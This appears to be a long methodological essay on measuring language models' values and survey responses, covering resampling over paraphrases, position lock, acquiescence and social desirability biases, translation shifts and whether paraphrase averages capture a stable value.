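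More complicated designs need a bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random, with replacement, from the original data and recalculates the score each time. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of a few thousand recalculated scores. The unit drawn matters, because drawing individual replies produces the same false precision as the single-version study.

If the claim is about these particular items, the researcher should keep every item and resample the versions within each one, keeping all of a version's repeats with it. If the items stand for a broader value, the researcher should resample whole items with their versions attached. An instruction used throughout the questionnaire must be resampled for all items at once, because its effects don't cancel between them. If the versions come from several generators, the researcher should resample by generator, although the interval will be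 rough with only three or four. Resampling can't widen the interval to account for a bias that every version shares.

To compare two models, each draw should use the same versions for both and record the difference in their scores, so that wording effects common to the two cancel. Including the variance between versions can still make a ranking less certain. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on computer tasks, treating the software around each model as a kind of prompt variant. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. With the additional variance included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

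The bootstrap has faults too. Drawing from $k$ versions shrinks the estimated variance by a factor of $(k-1)/k$, which is harmless for twenty versions but halves the estimate for two. Drawing scenarios at random also adds noise to each model's score, which makes the rankings agree less. For two of the twelve concordance coefficients that Didenko and colleagues report, the interval didn't contain the estimate. On the emancipative axis, for example, the concordance between rankings on different themes was 0.651, with an interval from 0.455 to 0.629.

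## Errors that averaging leaves in place

Rewordings from a single generator share its slant, which stays in their average without widening the interval. The same is true of any error that all the versions share, whether it comes from the answer format or from a tendency to agree or to give respectable answers. If $\theta$ is the model's position, $c$ is the shared error and $w_j$ is the pull of wording $j$, which is zero on average, the average over $k$ versions is

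$$\bar{s} = \theta + c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j.$$

Adding versions can make a reported result more misleading. If $c$ is 0.10 and the wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95 per cent interval contains $\theta$ about 83 per cent of the time with 4 versions, 48 per cent with 16, and 0.1 per cent with 100. The average becomes slightly more accurate, but the interval narrows around a value that differs from $\theta$ by $c$.

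The usual remedy for an error that averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove is to balance it with a second condition in which the error has the opposite sign. If the two conditions give $\theta + c$ and $\theta - c$, where $\theta$ is the value being measured and $c$ is the error, their average is $\theta$ and half their difference is $c$. When a study publishes only the average, readers can't tell how large the error is. If it is large enough, the average no longer measures $\theta$ at all.

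### When the answer follows the letter

Suppose that a model picks option "B" with probability $\lambda$ whatever it contains, and otherwise answers from the content, supporting some position with probability $\theta$. Its total support for the position is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\theta$ when the position is option B and $(1-\lambda)\theta$ when it is option A. The average over the two orders is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

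If $\theta$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the two orders give 0.95 and 0.45, and the average is 0.70. Balancing removes the advantage of "B" but also moves the estimate from 0.9 towards 0.5. The difference between the orders equals $\lambda$, so the researcher can recover 0.9 if the letter's effect doesn't depend on the content. With complete position lock, $\lambda$ is 1 and the average is 0.5 for every possible $\theta$, so the researcher can't recover $\theta$.

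In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. With the options in their original order, models differed a great deal in how evenly they spread their answers, but the question made little difference. Most people say "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year and split about evenly on their sex, but a given model spread its answers about as evenly on one question as on the other.

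Averaging over different orders of the options removed most of the differences between base models. Their answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

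An even split is arguably the right answer when a language model is asked its sex. The result matters for values because uniform answers still resemble some people's answers more than others'. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues reported in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are the closest to uniform in the opinion surveys used for that comparison. They found the same pattern with questions from the World Values Survey. Comparisons between a model and human groups should therefore include a simulated respondent who answers at random, to check whether the model resembles any real group more than it resembles that respondent.

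A model's bias toward the letter "A" can be measured by presenting the $n$ options in every order. Each option then appears behind "A" equally often, so a model that answers from the content should choose "A" with probability $1/n$. The excess over $1/n$ is called A-bias. It should be calculated separately for each question, because always choosing "A" on some questions and "B" on others can cancel out in the total.

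### Twenty Bs out of twenty

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (July 2026) tested this problem on newer models. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two defensible choices, such as consistency or mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order of the options and had to reply with a single letter.

On a dilemma about fairness and the aggregate good, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" all 20 times with the sides in one order and all 20 times with them reversed. It therefore chose each side 20 times and scored exactly 0.50, the same as a model that finds the two sides equally good. If a researcher wrote a hundred paraphrases of the dilemma and asked each one equally often in both orders, a model that always replied "B" would score 0.50 on every paraphrase and appear to have an exceptionally stable neutral position.

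Won and colleagues propose checking the answer letters for each dilemma separately. A model that answers based on content should change its letter when the options swap places. The lock fraction is the share of dilemmas on which the most common letter stays the same after the swap. They report it with a concentration index, the average across dilemmas of $2|P - 0.5|$, where $P$ is the balanced share of replies choosing one side. The index is 0 if every dilemma splits evenly and 1 if the model always takes the same side of each. The table shows the three models that had looked least committed.

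| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct connection | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Concentration | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Concentration | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Concentration | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

The original client was the software the researchers first used to access each model. For the two Claude models, it was a subscription command-line tool. DeepSeek returned no output over a direct connection unless it was allowed to reason first.

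A lock fraction needs a baseline, because a model with no preference will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders by chance. With 20 replies per order, each letter has a 41.2 per cent chance of a majority, and the rest are ties. The chance that the same letter gets a majority in both orders is $2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.34$, or about 6 dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are higher than chance would plausibly produce. Sonnet's 9 could plausibly be chance, so it and the lower figures in the table are not enough to establish a lock.

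The baseline is so high because the check treats a majority of 11 to 9 the same as one of 20 to 0. Using the actual splits makes the check more sensitive. A model with no preference would reply "B" 40 times out of 40 only about once in a trillion attempts, so Opus's 40 "B" replies on the fairness dilemma are almost certainly not due to chance.

The evidence that reasoning removes position lock is mixed. Opus's concentration nearly doubled when the researchers switched from the original client to a direct connection, with reasoning off in both. Allowing reasoning then reduced the number of locked dilemmas from 7 to 4 but did not raise the concentration, and Opus reasoned on only 18 per cent of the prompts. In a separate English test of Opus 5, a higher effort setting raised the share of replies with reasoning from 0 to 22 per cent, but at most one dilemma in 18 was locked at any setting. For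 DeepSeek, the client and the reasoning changed together, so either could explain the improvement. The study does show that the same model can look neutral through one client and committed through another, so a paper should name the client and its settings.

Dropping refusals may also explain some of the change. Opus refused to choose in 10.3 per cent of replies over the direct connection and in none through the original client. Won and colleagues excluded these refusals, which could raise the concentration if Opus refused mainly on dilemmas it found evenly balanced.

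Refusals also produced a false lock on one dilemma, where 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges. Some explained that the model could not reduce the choice to A or B, but the program that read the replies counted any "A" or "B" in the text as a choice, so the dilemma looked locked. Stricter parsing removed the lock. An error like this would affect every paraphrase that got the same kind of reply, so it helps to read some raw replies before attributing a lock to the model.

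Averaging opposite errors can also produce what looks like a modest effect. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked a small Qwen model 18 pairs of questions in both orders and measured how much the order changed the probability that the two answers disagreed. In human surveys this difference is usually close to zero. For one pair it was $-0.56$ with one assignment of the answer letters and $+0.92$ with the other. The average, $+0.18$, is far from both results. Kang recommends reporting the components beside the aggregate, and the same advice applies to any balanced score.

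### Agreeing with both sides

Polarity reversal separates position from bias on rating scales much as it does for yes-or-no questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, let $F$ be a model's average answer to items worded in one direction and $R$ its average answer to the reversed items, before any recoding. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimate the position and the bias as

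$$\hat{\theta} = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - 3.$$

A model that answers "4" to everything has $F = R = 4$, so its position is 3 and its bias is 1. The position is an artefact of the design, like the 0.50 from a locked model. When Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, five gave the same number for every item. With fully balanced scoring, each of the five would score at the midpoint on every trait and appear to have an average personality.

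The bias was also large in the other models, where it accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among 20,993 people. It showed most clearly in the correlation between the two kinds of item. People who agree more with "I worry about things" tend to agree less with "I keep my cool", and for neuroticism the correlation between the two averages was $-0.82$ among people but $+0.68$ across the models. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but still more than people. The study covers personality and attitudes to risk, so these percentages may differ for values.

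An incomplete set of reversals leaves part of the bias in the score. If a share $p$ of the versions are reversed and the researcher recodes them, the average is

$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b.$$

If 30 per cent of the paraphrases are reversed, 40 per cent of the bias remains. If thirty paraphrases are all worded in the same direction, all of it remains. An equal split cancels the bias fully only if the biased answers stay within the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, if the true score $\theta$ is 4.5 and the bias $b$ is 1, the forward item would give 5.5, but the scale stops at 5. The reversed item gives 2.5, which becomes 3.5 after recoding, so the average is 4.25 instead of 4.5.

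For a single model, the researcher can report $\hat{b}$ itself. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used twice $\hat{b}$, which is the average recoded score on forward items minus the average on reversed items. This difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and it averaged close to zero in a sample of about a million people. GPT-4's score was higher than 89 per cent of the human scores, so it was suggestive but within the human range.

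The direction of the bias can differ between models, even within the same family. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, the smaller of two Llama 2 models moved 1.9 towards agreement, while the larger moved 11.9 away from it on the same measure.

Answers to a pair of opposite questions can also be consistent with each other and still share an error. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several forms. When the question named both options, such as "valid" and "void", GPT-4o chose the first 62.7 per cent of the time. When asked whether it agreed with the first option, it gave answers that supported that option 41.8 per cent of the time, and when asked whether it disagreed, 43.5 per cent. A check for agreement bias that compared the last two results would find almost none, because they differ by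 less than two points, but both are about 20 points below the first.

Braun interprets the English results as a preference for the word "no". The counts for the "disagree" questions don't fit this interpretation well, because "no" there means accepting the first option, and all five models accepted it less often than when they saw both options. The counts look more like a lean against whatever claim the question mentions. Swapping "agree" for "disagree" can't cancel such a lean, because the claim stays the same. A better reversal would change the claim, for example by asking whether the clause is void. The form with both options may have its own bias, since it always listed the same option first, so we can't tell from these counts which figure is closer to the truth.

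### Respectable answers

Reversal also fails to remove a bias towards a particular view rather than a particular word. Suppose a model leans by $d$ towards the answer that sounds better. A forward item then gives $\theta + b + d$, and a reversed item gives $\theta - b + d$ after recoding. Their average is $\theta + d$, so $b$ cancels but $d$ remains. Paraphrasing doesn't remove $d$ because "very important" still sounds like the better answer to any accurate rewording of "How important is family in your life?"

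Social desirability bias is the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for it by varying how many items of a 100-item personality questionnaire they gave a model at once. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the more admired end of all five traits. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The average shift across traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and it was similar when the researchers replaced the items with hand-written paraphrases.

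Seeing more items may have helped the models recognize the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Alternatively, a model answering 20 items together may make its answers consistent with each other, which could exaggerate an existing lean. But consistency between answers can't easily explain why telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its scores about as much as showing it five items did, even when it saw only one item.

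Rewording every item to mean the opposite cut GPT-4's shift to 0.37 points, a little under half its original size. If desirability were the only cause, the shift should have stayed the same, so something else probably contributed, perhaps agreement bias or poor handling of negations. Salecha and colleagues found no other change that reduced the shift.

The experiment works as a diagnostic for any item bank. The researcher sends the items one at a time, then in groups, then one at a time with a sentence announcing the survey, and compares the averages. A difference shows that the apparent setting of the test affects the score. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a model might lean towards respectable answers in every condition. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares anonymous and public settings instead. Its measure is 1 if a model reports undesirable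 behaviour anonymously but chooses desirable behaviour in public, and $-1$ if it does the reverse.

These results come from old models, and newer evidence doesn't settle whether the problem has shrunk. In the 2026 study by Meyer and colleagues, models clustered near the middle of each trait once the scoring had separated out the response bias. This doesn't rule out a strong lean towards admired traits, because the study sent every item in a fresh conversation, and Salecha's GPT-4 scores were also fairly close to the middle when the model received one item at a time. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people and models with factorial surveys, in which short descriptions vary in several attributes at once. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of a sensitive attribute without asking about it directly.

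### A round trip through German

A shared error can also come from the method of paraphrasing. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reworded the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test by translating them into German and back with DeepL. In English, this changed 53 of the 62. Answers to the original and reworded English versions had a correlation of 0.920 across all five models, and the Spanish and French correlations were slightly higher. Yet the English economic scores of four models moved to the right by 0.906 to 2.469 points.

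A high correlation is compatible with a large shift in the economic score. The correlation measures whether the same propositions still get the higher and lower answers, so it would be exactly 1 if every answer rose by the same amount. The economic score is the sum of points from 18 of the propositions, divided by 8, plus a constant. Small changes that favour the same side therefore accumulate.

Suppose that moving an answer by one step, from "disagree" to "agree" for example, is worth 2.5 points before the division. Eight such steps to the right would raise the economic score by $8 \times 2.5 / 8 = 2.5$, about the largest shift in the study. To see what they would do to the correlation, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the original answers across propositions and $\sigma_D^2$ the variance of the changes. If the changes are unrelated to the original answers, then

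$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_D^2}}.$$

Some propositions are left-wing and others right-wing, so a move to the right means agreeing more with some and less with others. If such a move raises four answers by one step, lowers four by one step and leaves the other 54 unchanged, the variance of the changes, $\sigma_D^2$, is $8/62 \approx 0.13$. If the variance of the answers, $\sigma^2$, is 1, the correlation is 0.94. The changes cancel in the average raw answer, but all eight move the economic score in the same direction.

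Chance probably explains only part of the movement. Based on the variation between runs of the official English version, two averages of four runs would typically differ by about 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the model. That could explain much of the smallest shift but hardly the largest. The researchers also ran the two versions in separate sessions, and they caution against attributing the difference to wording alone. The four models' results are not independent confirmations either, because all four models received the same 62 propositions, and a few whose meaning had changed could have shifted every result.

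The shift also affected the comparison between languages. When the reworded questionnaires replaced the official ones, the Spanish economic score moved left relative to the English one by 0.9 to 2.2 points for four of the five models. A rightward shift in English alone would produce roughly this result. Someone who used only the reworded questionnaires might have reported that most of these models are further left in Spanish, even though much of the gap came from the English rewording.

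Researchers can detect such a shift by reporting the average change in the recoded answers on each axis alongside the correlation. Rewording the propositions with a second method would help show whether the translator caused the shift. It would not show which wording is closer to the model's own position, because the official propositions could be the slanted ones.

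## Whether the versions still measure the same value

Correcting for shared errors only makes sense if the model has a position to recover and every version of the question measures it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether voters have such positions, because people often answer the same survey question differently the second time. Much of that argument also applies to language models.

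### Why voters change their answers

In January and again in June 1980, the National Election Studies asked the same Americans whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to reduce spending. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same broad answer both times, and that about 30 per cent could have done so by chance. In 1964, Philip Converse had concluded from similar results that many people have no real opinion on such issues and pick an answer almost at random.

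Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions instead. If a question and its answer categories are vague, someone with a settled opinion can reasonably choose one answer in January and another in June. Achen estimated the size of this error, corrected the main earlier study for it, and found the questions caused nearly all the inconsistency. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reduced the error by averaging many survey items on one broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. The more items they averaged, the more stable people's measured positions became, until they were nearly as stable as party identification. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single items did.

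For models, the argument is that a value is whatever persists across all the admissible ways of asking about it. No admissible wording is more correct than the others, and each has some effect on the answer, so the quantity to measure is the mean over wordings. A study that uses a single wording is estimating that same mean from a sample of one.

In Zaller and Feldman's account, most people have no ready-made opinion as specific as a survey question. They have a mixture of partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. One man in an earlier interview study couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was angry at people who cheated on welfare. Averaging his answers over fifty wordings would produce a number, but he would still be undecided.

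The questionnaire also affects which considerations come to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 per cent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 per cent when interviewers asked beforehand whether Russia should admit American reporters.

A steadier average can't settle this dispute, because both accounts predict one. Suppose that a share $p$ of a person's considerations favour a policy, and that each answer follows one consideration drawn at random. The average of $k$ answers then has a mean of $p$ and a variance of

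$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

If the person instead has a fixed position $\theta$, and each answer adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the average has mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2/k$. The variance of both averages shrinks at the same rate, $1/k$. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) make this objection to Ansolabehere and colleagues in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, arguing that averaging reduces random noise from any source, including noise in the opinions themselves.

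Freeder and colleagues looked for people whose answers stayed unstable after averaging. They used four economic questions that 475 Americans answered in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging all four questions instead of using one raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who correctly said which presidential candidate was further left on all four issues, and only 0.36 among those who got none right. Both groups answered the same questions, so vague wording is a poor explanation for the gap. A group whose members mostly hold similar moderate views would also show a low correlation, but the researchers report similar results with other measures of stability. They estimate that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

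Researchers can separate these explanations more easily with a model, because a new conversation normally contains no trace of the last answer. If the model's answers then vary more across wordings than across repeats of the same wording, the extra variation may mean that different wordings bring up different sets of what Zaller and Feldman call considerations.

If the wording of a question affects the model's answer, the average depends on the mix of wordings. Suppose a model supports euthanasia 70 per cent of the time when the question mentions suffering and 40 per cent of the time when it mentions ending a life. A set with two wordings that mention suffering and eight that mention ending a life averages 46 per cent. With the proportions reversed, the average is 64 per cent.

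A model's average answer depends on which wordings are included, just as a country's measured average rainfall depends on where the gauges are. That dependence doesn't mean the country has no rainfall, but meteorologists can weight their gauges by area, and there is no obvious equivalent for wordings. Real user messages come closest, but only for questions that people actually ask chatbots. For other questions, the researcher has to decide which wordings are admissible, and two careful teams could decide differently. The mean therefore describes the model's answers to one team's population of wordings. Whether it also describes the model's values depends on how similar the answers are across reasonable choices of that population.

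### When the versions are too much alike

Restricting a set to very close paraphrases avoids much of this problem, but the average may then measure something narrower than the intended value. Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged different questions about the economy, not fifty versions of one question. The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a narrow trait that looks broad because a questionnaire asks about it many times in slightly different words. Gregory Boyle similarly argued in 1991 that high agreement between the items of a scale may just mean that the items repeat each other.

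Suppose that respondents, human or model, answer one version of one item, and that 30 per cent of the variance between them comes from the broad value, 50 per cent from whatever is peculiar to the item, and 20 per cent from noise due to wording and chance. Averaging each respondent's answers to ten different items would shrink both the item-specific variance and the noise, whereas averaging over ten versions of one item would shrink only the noise.

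| Design | Reliability | Correlation with the broad value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten items, one wording each | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One item, ten wordings | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| One item, 100 wordings | 0.998 | 0.61 |

Reliability here is the share of the variance that a similar set of questions would reproduce. Paraphrases score far higher on this than more varied questions do, although they measure the broad value worse. With thirty versions of "How important is family in your life?", researchers could measure very precisely how a model answers that question. They would learn little about whether it would advise someone to turn down a job abroad to look after a parent, which is also part of valuing family.

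A stricter check on paraphrases narrows what they cover, which is a problem if the researcher expects them to cover a broad value. It is better to keep the versions of each item close in meaning and get the breadth from different items. Reliability should then be calculated across items, after averaging the versions of each one, because calculating it across all the prompts would count every paraphrase as new evidence about the value.

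### Tests that could tell drift from noise

If a model's answers vary more across paraphrases than across repeats of the same wording, chance can't be the only cause. The model might be reacting to the sound of a word or to a real change in the question. Neither van Nuenen and Sachdeva's repeated prompts nor Tosato and colleagues' shuffled items can show how much of the extra variance comes from a change of meaning.

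Four other tests could help with that.

| Test | If the wording effects are incidental | If the versions ask different things |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the effects across models | Each model shifts in its own direction | Most models shift the same way, and so do people |
| Code the changes of meaning in advance | The codes don't predict the shifts | Changes of scope, obligation or agent predict them |
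| Relate each version to other items | All versions have similar relations | Some versions go with different items |
| Predict behaviour | The average predicts better than a typical single wording | Particular wordings predict particular behaviour better than the average does |

The comparison across models uses the two parts of the wording variance, $\sigma_v^2$ for shifts that all models share and $\sigma_{pv}^2$ for shifts that differ between them. The shared fraction is

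$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_{pv}^2}.$$

If models share a high fraction of a rewording's effect, that suggests the rewording changed the question's meaning, because unrelated quirks should move models in different directions. It isn't proof, since the models may share a dislike of a particular phrase. Putting the same versions to random groups of people would help distinguish these explanations. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" moved two related Flan-T5 models in opposite directions, which looks like a quirk. Ending a question with "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" from nearly every model tested, which looks like a change of meaning. Hung's estimates also contain a large shared part, but they come from changes of format.

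For the second test, people who haven't seen any answers would mark how each rewording changes the original. The researcher then fits a regression such as

$$w_j = \beta_1\,\text{scope}_j + \beta_2\,\text{obligation}_j + \beta_3\,\text{agent}_j + u_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the shift in the answer and $u_j$ is the part that the codes don't explain. The codes should record a direction, so that the test can fail. For the citizenship pair, moving from "should" to "responsibility" ought to lower support. If the codes explain most of the wording variance, the set contains several questions, and the researcher should separate them before averaging. If they explain almost none of it, incidental effects become more likely, although the coders may have missed a distinction that matters.

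Nobody seems to have run this regression on models' answers to value questions. The exclusions that Chidichimo and colleagues applied to ValueConsistency could serve as a first set of codes. A study could then compare the excluded pairs with the rest, giving each version in its own prompt. The codes should probably also include point of view, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story in the third person changed more than a quarter of verdicts.

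### Whether a version behaves like the others

The third test comes from educational and psychological testing, where it has two common forms. An analysis of differential item functioning compares respondents from different groups who have the same overall position, and asks whether they answer an item differently. An invariance test compares the statistical relation between the items and the construct across groups or forms of a questionnaire. Adapted to paraphrases, a simple model for respondent $p$ and version $j$ is

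$$y_{jp} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\theta_p + e_{jp}.$$

The respondent's position is $\theta_p$. The intercept $\tau_j$ is how easy the version is to agree with, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on the position. If two versions have the same loading but different intercepts, one raises everybody's answer by the same amount than the other would. An average over both still ranks respondents correctly, as long as all of them answer both. A version with a loading near zero measures something else. Smith used similar reasoning to compare "welfare" with "assistance to the poor", checking which other attitudes went with each answer.

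This test needs many respondents, and a single model is only one. A researcher could treat different models as the sample, but many of them are closely related. Personas provide a larger sample, but the variation comes from the roles the researcher wrote. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues used personas this way, the answers didn't separate clearly into the five personality factors found in people.

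Passing the invariance test would be weaker evidence for a model than for people, because the text of a questionnaire already contains much of its structure. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 rewrites of each item in a 38-item survey and averaged their embeddings. Items meant to measure the same thing still had similar embeddings, before anyone had answered a question. Feng and colleagues treat this similarity as information about how the survey's designers defined their constructs, and use people's answers to learn how the items work in practice. A model that answered only from word associations might reproduce the designers' structure and pass the test.

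The writer's intention is an even poorer guide to what a version measures. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) wanted replies to real requests for advice, with each reply expressing one of Schwartz's values. When they first asked GPT-4o to write replies aimed at particular values, only 11.25 per cent aligned with their targets. They then asked for five varied replies to each request. Participants rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. If a reply appealed mainly to people who valued security, the researchers classed it as an item about security, whatever its writer had intended. The same procedure would work for paraphrases, though it needs a few dozen people for each version.

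### Hiding what the item is about

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to a drift experiment on models. The researchers rewrote all 84 items from two questionnaires, the 40-item version of Schwartz's and a 44-item personality inventory, so that the value or trait each item measured was harder to recognize. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The response scales and scoring direction stayed the same, and eight open models answered both versions.

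The trait an item was meant to measure explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's scores on the original personality items, but only 24 per cent on the rewritten ones. The figure fell in all eight models. Grouping the items at random would give about 9 per cent. For Schwartz's items, the figure fell from 53 to 43 per cent, with 23 per cent expected from random groups. This fall appeared in only five of the eight models and could be due to chance ($p = 0.078$).

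Song and colleagues conclude that models give consistent answers partly because they recognize what the questionnaire is measuring. But rewriting the items may also have changed what they measure. For example, a talkative person might well reject a description of someone who keeps talking long after everyone else has run out of things to say, because it makes the person sound tedious. Song and colleagues' checks show that the constructs became harder to identify, but not that the new items measure the same traits in people.

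One result favours their explanation. After the rewriting, questionnaire scores agreed better, on average, with scores based on replies to realistic requests. If the rewriting had only damaged the items, agreement should have fallen. Training as an assistant also seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised the share of variation explained on the original Schwartz items from 42 to 61 per cent, but left it at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. (The $p$-value for this contrast was 0.0625, or 1 in 16, which is the smallest possible for a one-sided test on the signs of four differences.)

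Freeder and colleagues found something similar among voters. Knowing which positions belong together makes people's answers more stable, but the researchers acknowledge that some respondents may just be repeating their party's position. A model that recognizes an item about power or kindness could likewise give the answer that usually goes with it.

Averaging over close paraphrases would not remove the effect of a model recognizing which value a question is about, because every paraphrase keeps the cue. Thirty rewordings of an item about wanting to be rich will all be recognizably about wealth, so their average may be a very stable measure of how the model answers when it recognizes a question about wealth. A researcher who suspects this effect could add a few indirect versions, check with people that they measure the same value, and report the average of the indirect versions separately.

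### One item in 625 situations

*Do LLMs Have Values?* makes the largest claim for a stable core, concluding that advanced models have a concentrated "value core". It tests 106 models on World Values Survey items, setting each item in 625 backgrounds that combine four features of a situation (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels of pressure. It then converts each model's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The study finds that the scores move with the situation but stay around a centre that is usually far from the averages of human populations. For 11 of 21 representative models, the total variance was smaller than in any national group of human respondents.

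These situations vary the background and not the survey question, so they are not paraphrases. A person can reasonably put more weight on security when the community is in danger. That doesn't make the person inconsistent or change what the question means. Differences in answers between situations therefore aren't variance due to wording, and stable answers across situations don't show that answers would be stable across wordings.

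The comparison with countries is also hard to interpret, because the spread within a country comes from differences between people, while a model's spread comes from putting one model into many situations. One Norwegian answering in 625 imaginary situations would probably also vary less than the population of Norway. It would be better to give the same situations to individual people and measure how much each person's answers vary. Any set of scores has an average, so having one isn't enough to show that a model has a core set of values.

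The amount of movement also differed greatly between models. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.065 on the study's measure of dispersion, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.480. The study calculates this figure after reducing the ten values to a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally. But with a gap that wide, it's hard to say that all advanced models share one kind of stability. The survey also wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values. Five language models decided which items counted for or against each value, and errors in those decisions would move the centre without making it less stable.

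The results are still useful for writing paraphrases. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the situation, while scores for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence hardly changed. If some versions of an item about power happen to mention hardship or a superior, their average is more likely to mix different answers than the average of a similar set about benevolence. The study therefore supports the idea that some values persist across circumstances better than others, but it doesn't show that a mean over paraphrases measures a persistent value.

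### From questionnaires to free answers

If a questionnaire average measures a value, it should help predict what the model does elsewhere. Song and colleagues tested this with the requests and replies from *Value Portrait*. They calculated how likely each of the eight models was to produce each reply, and ranked Schwartz's ten values by the likelihood of the replies that expressed them. The rankings from the 40-item and 21-item forms of Schwartz's questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from replies. In every model, both forms correlated less with the replies than with each other.

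Part of this gap may arise because GPT-4o wrote the replies, and the models under test tended to assign them lower probability than their own. When Song and colleagues ranked the five replies to each request alongside ten that the model had written, the most likely of the five ranked 5.7th on average. If all fifteen had been equally typical of the model, the expected rank would have been about 2.7.

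Some of the links between replies and values are probably due to chance too. Han and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations between replies and values, with an average of 46 people rating each reply, and kept the 549 that were statistically significant and larger than 0.3 in size. If no reply had any real connection with a value, about 220 would still have passed. Song and colleagues used only the positive correlations among these, which have the same problem. Such chance links would weaken the correlation with any questionnaire, even a good one.

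The replies measure the intended values in people, at least weakly. In participants held out from the analysis, questionnaire scores predicted which replies they would identify with. The intended value explained 8.4 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of the replies, compared with 2.3 per cent expected by chance. It explained no more of the variation in the models' likelihoods than would be expected by chance.

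*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, choices and free answers on the same situations. It used 5,144 situations from four collections, including *Value Portrait*, and tested 35 model configurations. Each configuration rated every possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Among the 17 configurations with enough data, the median correlation between value profiles from ratings and choices was 0.73, and between those from ratings and free answers it was 0.43. The median correlation between profiles from the 40-item questionnaire and free answers, available for 14 configurations, was 0.04.

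In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it concentrated on legal options, safety and regaining control. A person's answers might vary in much the same way, since advice that sounds good alone may look less urgent beside an alternative. Averaging the three results would hide these differences.

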